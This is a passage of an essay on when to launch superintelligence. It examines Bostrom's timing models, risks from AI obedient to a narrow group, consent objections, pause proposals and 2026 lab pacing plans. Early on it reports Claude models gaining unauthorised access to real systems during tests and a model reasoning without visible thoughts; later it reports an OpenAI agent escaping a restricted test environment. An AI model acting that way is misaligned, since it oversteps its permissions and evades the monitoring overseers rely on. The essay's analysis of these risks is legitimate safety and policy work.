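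Checking what a model has learnt may also become harder. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. People who monitor a model by reading its reasoning may therefore miss more of its faults.

Claude has also misbehaved outside fictional scenarios. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The company had removed the models' cybersecurity safeguards for the tests, and a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor security, but also to the models' willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task and to their "motivated reasoning".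 Motivated reasoning is especially worrying in an AI that is supposed to judge whether an order is legitimate. People who stage coups usually claim to be saving the country, and an AI that wanted to finish its task might believe them too readily.

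## Do the expected benefits outweigh the risks, and is delay better?

Nobody can yet tell whether an AI would refuse to help with a power grab, so one response is to delay superintelligence until developers can. But about 62 million people die every year, and aligned superintelligence might save many of them. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* weighs the two dangers only for people alive now. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an illness that will otherwise kill the patient. He thinks Russian roulette is a bad analogy because someone who refuses to play isn't already dying.

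Suppose that people can expect to live another *L* years on average if the launch succeeds, and *S* years if nobody ever launches. If the launch has a probability *p* of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *p*)*L* > *S*, or *p* < 1 − *S*/*L*.

With *S* at 40 years and *L* at 1,400, as given earlier, the limit on *p* is about 97%. The 1,400 years come from holding everyone's risk of death at about 0.07% a year (1/0.0007 ≈ 1,400).

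This limit depends heavily on *L*. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, *L* would be 60 and the limit would fall to 33%. The model also assumes that everyone gets the treatment, which some readers doubted. If only one person in ten got it and the rest lived their usual 40 years, the average would be 176 years and the limit would be 77%. Nine people in ten would then be risking their lives without gaining any extra years. Access matters for aligned AI in particular, because whoever controlled it could decide who got the treatment.

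### How long should people wait?

Safety research should lower *p* over time, so people can also launch later. In Bostrom's next model, people have a 1 in 40 chance of dying each year before the launch (*m*₀) and a 1 in 1,400 chance after a successful one (*m*₁). The risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed percentage each year, which corresponds to a continuous rate *r*. Life expectancy is highest if people launch once the risk has fallen to

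*p*\* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but about 2.5% of people die that year, before they can benefit. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the added safety outweighs those deaths. The formula gives these waiting times.

| Risk if people launch now | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Launch now | Launch now | 7 months | 8 months |
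| 20% | Launch now | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | Launch now | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 14 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Long waits make sense only when the risk is high and falls at a moderate speed. If safety improves very fast, people don't need to wait long, and if it hardly improves, they gain little by waiting. For example, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year, the formula favours launching immediately, despite an even chance of killing everyone.

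Bostrom then adds discounting and quality of life to the model. Without them, if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years. If people discount future years of life by 3% a year, the centuries they might gain count for less, and the best wait rises to 11.3 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, the wait falls to 6.7 years. Even if life after the launch were infinitely good, the best wait would still be about 3.6 years, because people would want to improve their chance of reaching it.

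Extra years of life may also be worth less to people who already have many left. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately. Adjusting Bostrom's formulas for this, using a typical value from health economics, brings the wait from 6.7 years back up to about 8.4.

The best launch date also differs from person to person. Someone who is 85 or gravely ill may not live to see a launch in ten years, while a healthy 20-year-old has time to wait for a safer one. Poor people have less to lose and, on average, fewer years left. Giving priority to the worst off would therefore usually make the best date earlier.

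### Swift to harbour, slow to berth

In a more elaborate model, Bostrom separates the time it takes to develop AGI from any pause between developing it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest just after AGI exists, because researchers can then test the real system and use it to help with the research. Very rapid progress might last weeks or months, and fairly fast progress about another year. After that, progress would slow because the easier problems would already be solved.

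In many of Bostrom's scenarios, the best policy is to develop AGI quickly and then pause for a few months or years before launching it, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would end the pause early if the system keeps passing safety tests and wait longer if it keeps failing. He would also keep the pause fairly short, because AI nearly as capable as the paused system might already be spreading biological weapons or provoking wars.

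This advice addresses the risks of misaligned AI better than those of aligned AI. Testing a finished system may show whether it obeys, but courts and legislatures can't learn to restrain its owner in a few months. During the pause, a company or government would also have AGI that nobody else could use, and exclusive access makes a coup easier. A pause that made the AI more obedient without limiting who could give it orders might lower the risk of extinction but raise the risk of dictatorship.

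### Adding a future worse than death

Bostrom's models have two main outcomes, a long life or an early death. In an online discussion of the paper, a reader objected that AI could also make life worse than death, for example by trapping many people in servitude. The reader thought this could easily happen if powerful people aligned AI with themselves.

Including this outcome requires one more term. Suppose that it has a probability *q* and a value of −*H*, where death is worth zero. Launching then beats never launching when

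(1 − *p* − *q*)*L* − *qH* > *S*, or *q* < (1 − *p* − *S*/*L*)/(1 + *H*/*L*).

As an example with invented numbers, let *S*/*L* be 0.03, close to Bostrom's figure, and let *p* be 10%. Suppose it would take eight long, good lives to make up for one person's share of the terrible outcome, so *H* is 8*L*. The limit on *q* is then 0.87/9, or about 9.7%. It would be 43.5% if *H* were equal to *L*, and about 0.9% if *H* were 100*L*.

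Even a fairly small *q* greatly reduces how much risk of extinction is worth taking. With *H* at 8*L*, a 5% chance of the terrible outcome lowers the limit on *p* from 97% to 52%. By nonplus's estimate, there is a 23% chance that a tiny group ends up in control if AI is aligned, or about 21% overall when *p* is 10%. For *q* to exceed 9.7%, almost half of those groups would have to make life far worse than death for people in general. That seems too pessimistic, since rulers with obedient machines would not need anyone's labour, though a ruler who enjoyed domination might want subjects anyway.

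Another reader suggested that Bostrom had left such outcomes out on purpose. His paper covers only "mundane" considerations and sets aside "arcane" ones such as digital minds and aliens. Someone replied that fates worse than death are not arcane, since people suffer them every day. Medicine that could keep a patient healthy for 1,400 years could also keep a prisoner alive that long. This is a fair criticism of using the simple model to decide whether to launch, although Bostrom warns that his analysis does not support any particular policy.

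### Whose wishes count?

Häggström's *Full speed ahead!* criticises the paper for counting only people alive today and for reducing what they want to their own wellbeing. The model gives no weight to the concern that Häggström and many other people have for future generations. Most people would also be appalled at accepting even a 1% risk of universal death for the chance to live to 1,000. Launching on their behalf because the calculation favours it would be extreme paternalism.

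Häggström would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence, and is shocked that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. A consequentialist might reply that consent matters only if it leads to better results. Requiring consent probably would lead to better results here, since a government that had to persuade billions of people would find it harder to build AI that served only itself.

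Several readers made similar complaints. One pointed out that people want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom answered that although love for children is a reason to wait, love for elderly parents is a reason to hurry. He agreed that the wish for the world not to end would need a different analysis. When another reader called indifference to future generations sociopathic, he replied that governments spend much more on their present citizens than on people who will live centuries from now, and often leave those people with debts. That is true, but neglecting future people is very different from risking that there will be none.

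Bostrom also denied that a 97% risk of extinction would be acceptable. He said the simplest model is meant only to show when launching raises life expectancy, and that it leaves out fairness and much else. Häggström had anticipated this defence and called it a "motte-and-bailey" tactic, in which someone makes a bold claim but retreats to a modest one when challenged. Bostrom conceded that people might quote the paper in this way.

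The other main complaint was that superintelligence isn't the only way to live longer. Ordinary medicine might slow ageing, and cryonics (freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later) might let some people wait for superintelligence. Bostrom agrees that progress on either would make a longer delay better for people alive now. But he thinks cryonics is unlikely to catch on, because hardly anyone has signed up even though current methods may already preserve people well enough.

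### What if future generations count?

Delay looks much less harmful on the impersonal view, which gives future people full weight. Galaxies will still be there in a century, so waiting a few decades loses almost nothing compared with a permanent mistake. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) weighs the one-off risk of launching superintelligence against the other dangers humanity faces while it waits. In this model, the best time to launch is when another year of safety research would lower the launch risk by no more than the risk from those other dangers during that year.

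Suppose, with invented numbers, that other dangers have a 0.1% chance of ending civilisation each year. If the risk from AI starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year, waiting about 29 years, until the risk is just under 1%, gives humanity the best chance of survival. In Bostrom's model, the best wait for the same AI risk is eight months. The wait is shorter almost entirely because his model is based only on the interests of people alive today, slightly more than half of whom would die during those 29 years.

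Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity. If the other dangers in the example were five times as large, people should launch at a risk of about 4.5%. Binder also warns that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept higher risks than humanity as a whole would. Spreading safety techniques therefore doesn't always make people safer, because it may lead such actors to launch when the risk is still too high for everyone else.

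Someone who cares mostly about people alive today, but a little about the future, would choose something in between. One reader adapted Bostrom's model to people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 5% a year. Selfish people should launch after about nine years, at a risk of 32%. People willing to give up the 10% could wait about 22 years, which would halve the risk to 16%.

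On the impersonal view, a temporary delay may do little harm, but a permanent one could forfeit most of the future's potential value if it meant that humanity never left the solar system. Bostrom worries that a brief pause could become a permanent ban, perhaps because each generation of leaders would be healthy enough to prefer waiting a little longer.

### Would delay make aligned AI safer?

In the timing models, safety improves while people wait. This is plausible for misalignment, because researchers can keep working on it. But the harms of aligned AI depend on laws, institutions and the people in power, which can get worse as well as better.

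In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a halt that might last for decades. Their main concern is a takeover by misaligned AI. But they argue that even if researchers solved alignment quickly, world leaders would probably want at least several years to deal with power concentration, misuse and mass unemployment. Leaders could also require progress on those problems before lifting the halt.

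The United States and China would lead the agreement, which would ban training a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek, a Chinese company, used for its R1 model. Training with more than 10²² would need approval. Anyone with more than 16 top-end AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The agreement would also ban research aimed at superintelligence, because better methods cut the calculations needed for the same results by about two-thirds each year. Without the research ban, matching a model trained at the original limit would take only about 1/700 as many calculations after six years, and inspectors might eventually have to monitor home computers.

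The governments enforcing the halt could become too powerful. They would track chips, question researchers and punish countries that refused to join, under a council that started with only two members. Bostrom warns that a strong system of control could become totalitarian, and that an exemption for national security could move the most advanced work into secret military projects, where a coup would be easier to prepare. AI might also advance explosively after the pause if people developed better chips and methods during it.

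Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse some of these powers, but think the present course is much more dangerous. They expect that if a private company built aligned superintelligence soon, one to ten people would control it. The American government already inspects nuclear facilities, restricts the publication of nuclear research and conducts extensive surveillance. The public could limit any new powers by defining them narrowly and requiring several countries to approve their use. This is a good reply if the alternative is superintelligence in a few years with hardly any public oversight, but a weaker one if several companies and countries would otherwise have AI of similar quality.

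The example below uses the extended formula to give a rough sense of how much depends on this dispute. The probabilities are invented, *H* stays at 8*L*, and the lives lost while waiting are left out. Each result is a share of *L*, the value of a successful launch.

| Policy | Chance everyone dies (*p*) | Chance of an outcome worse than death (*q*) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 10% | 6% | 0.36 |
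| Delay, with time well used | 5% | 4% | 0.59 |
| Delay, with power concentrated | 5% | 8% | 0.23 |

Both delays halve the risk of extinction, but one is much better than launching now and the other is worse. One extra percentage point of *q* cancels out a nine-point fall in *p*, so a delay that lowers *p* by five points does harm if it raises *q* by more than about 0.6 points. Someone who thought the terrible outcome was no worse than death would set *H* at zero, which would make both delays better than launching now.

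How much a delay helps also depends on the harm. Governments could use the time to work out how to share the profits from AI, how to protect digital minds and who may claim resources in space. They could also roll out better defences against engineered pathogens. But the damage from job losses depends mostly on how fast AI replaces workers, not on when it starts. A slower pace throughout would be better for workers than a long halt followed by a sudden rush, which could make unemployment worse.

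Delay could also change who leads in AI. Scher and colleagues think that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A pause by both the United States and China without wider enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use up its lead on extra safety work, because this requires no new enforcement system and ends by itself. Giving up the lead this way could also make power more equal, although rivals that caught up might be less scrupulous.

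### The proposals of 2026

AI companies have begun to support some forms of delay. In June 2026, Anthropic called for the option to pause, and a few days later OpenAI proposed an international organisation that could slow frontier development when necessary, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. The proposals became more specific in November.

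On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using "perplexity" as a common measure of AI progress. Developers train a language model partly by having it predict text, and perplexity measures how uncertain its predictions are. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among ten equally likely words or word fragments. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that much of what modern AI can do comes from getting better at predicting text. He also published OpenAI's own scores, even though they would help its competitors. Laboratories could agree on perplexity limits and not cross each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough.

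Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, developed the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want limits on how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a laboratory would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify the first limit, who would check that laboratories obeyed it, or what would happen if one didn't. OpenAI argues that cautious companies need shared rules so that they don't fall behind. In September, it paused work on its strongest models after an agent broke out of a restricted test environment, and it says the pause was costly.

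On the same day, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that Anthropic was postponing the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mostly to improve its security and alignment. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. These delays are far shorter than the decades Scher and colleagues have in mind, but they show that a leading company will accept some delay without waiting for its rivals to agree.

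Anthropic responded to the perplexity proposal on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes shared measures and publishes Anthropic's scores, but doubts that perplexity would work well as the basis for a limit. Perplexity measures a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which it learns to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit on perplexity would therefore miss much of what makes a model capable, and developers could get round it by doing more reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks a complete system of limits would have to make up for these drawbacks.

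Even a perfect measure would do little to reduce the harms of aligned AI. Laboratories would pass a limit by showing that they could monitor their models, without having to show that they had put checks on the people giving the orders. An AI that told its developers everything it was doing could pass while it helped them take over a country. Shared limits might still reduce this danger indirectly. If the leading company had to stop at a limit while its rivals caught up, it would lose the large lead that makes a coup easier. OpenAI also mentions competition as a protection against concentrated power. But if a few companies set the limits among themselves, they would be deciding for everyone else.

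### Deciding without good numbers

Nobody knows *p*, *q* or *H*, and reasonable guesses can give opposite answers. If *p* is 10% and *H* is 8*L*, launching is worth 0.72*L* when *q* is 2%, but −0.45*L* when *q* is 15%. Never launching is worth 0.03*L* in both cases.

In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves distinguishes two kinds of ignorance about the future. In the first, there is no reason to think an action more likely than its alternative to cause some distant harm. Helping someone across a road might, by some chain of accidents, lead to the birth of a future dictator, but not helping might too, so the possibilities cancel out. The second kind is harder to deal with because there are specific reasons on both sides and no good way to weigh them. Delaying AI is like this, since it gives democracies time to write laws but also gives autocracies time to catch up. Someone weighing a delay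 might reasonably have a range of probabilities rather than a single one, and the best policy may differ across the range.

DiGiovanni, who wrote the guide to s-risks, thinks the difficulty goes deeper because of "unawareness". People can't assign sensible probabilities to outcomes they have never thought of or have imagined only vaguely. The chemists who introduced CFCs as safe refrigerants around 1930 could not have accounted for damage to the ozone layer, because nobody knew that CFCs could cause it. DiGiovanni argues that an impartial consequentialist who takes this seriously often has no good reason to think one policy better than another. That doesn't make the policies equally good. If they were, a small extra benefit would make one of them better, but when the uncertainty is this great, she would still have no good reason to think that policy better.

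She may still be able to compare two versions of the same policy. Suppose *q* is between 2% and 15%, and requiring several independent parties to approve any change in whom an AI obeys would cut *q* by a tenth. If *H* is 8*L*, the rule would be worth between about 0.02*L* and 0.14*L*. Since the rule would help at any value of *q* in that range, she could recommend it without knowing whether aligned AI would do net harm.

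DiGiovanni's objection applies here too, because the rule might have bad effects that nobody has foreseen. One response, called "bracketing", which DiGiovanni has helped develop, is for a decision-maker to set aside the effects they are clueless about and act on the rest. But the choice of which effects to set aside can change the resulting advice. Many people would find bracketing more reasonable than giving no advice, though that doesn't make it correct.

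The same approach gives some guidance about delay. A government that wants to pause AI can set an end date, so that continuing the pause requires a new decision, and divide the power to enforce it among countries that don't trust one another. It can fund research on verifying how chips are being used, which would be useful whether a pause began next year or in ten years. It can also use the pause to limit what AI's owners may do with it, since a delay that only makes AI more obedient does little to protect people from whoever controls it.
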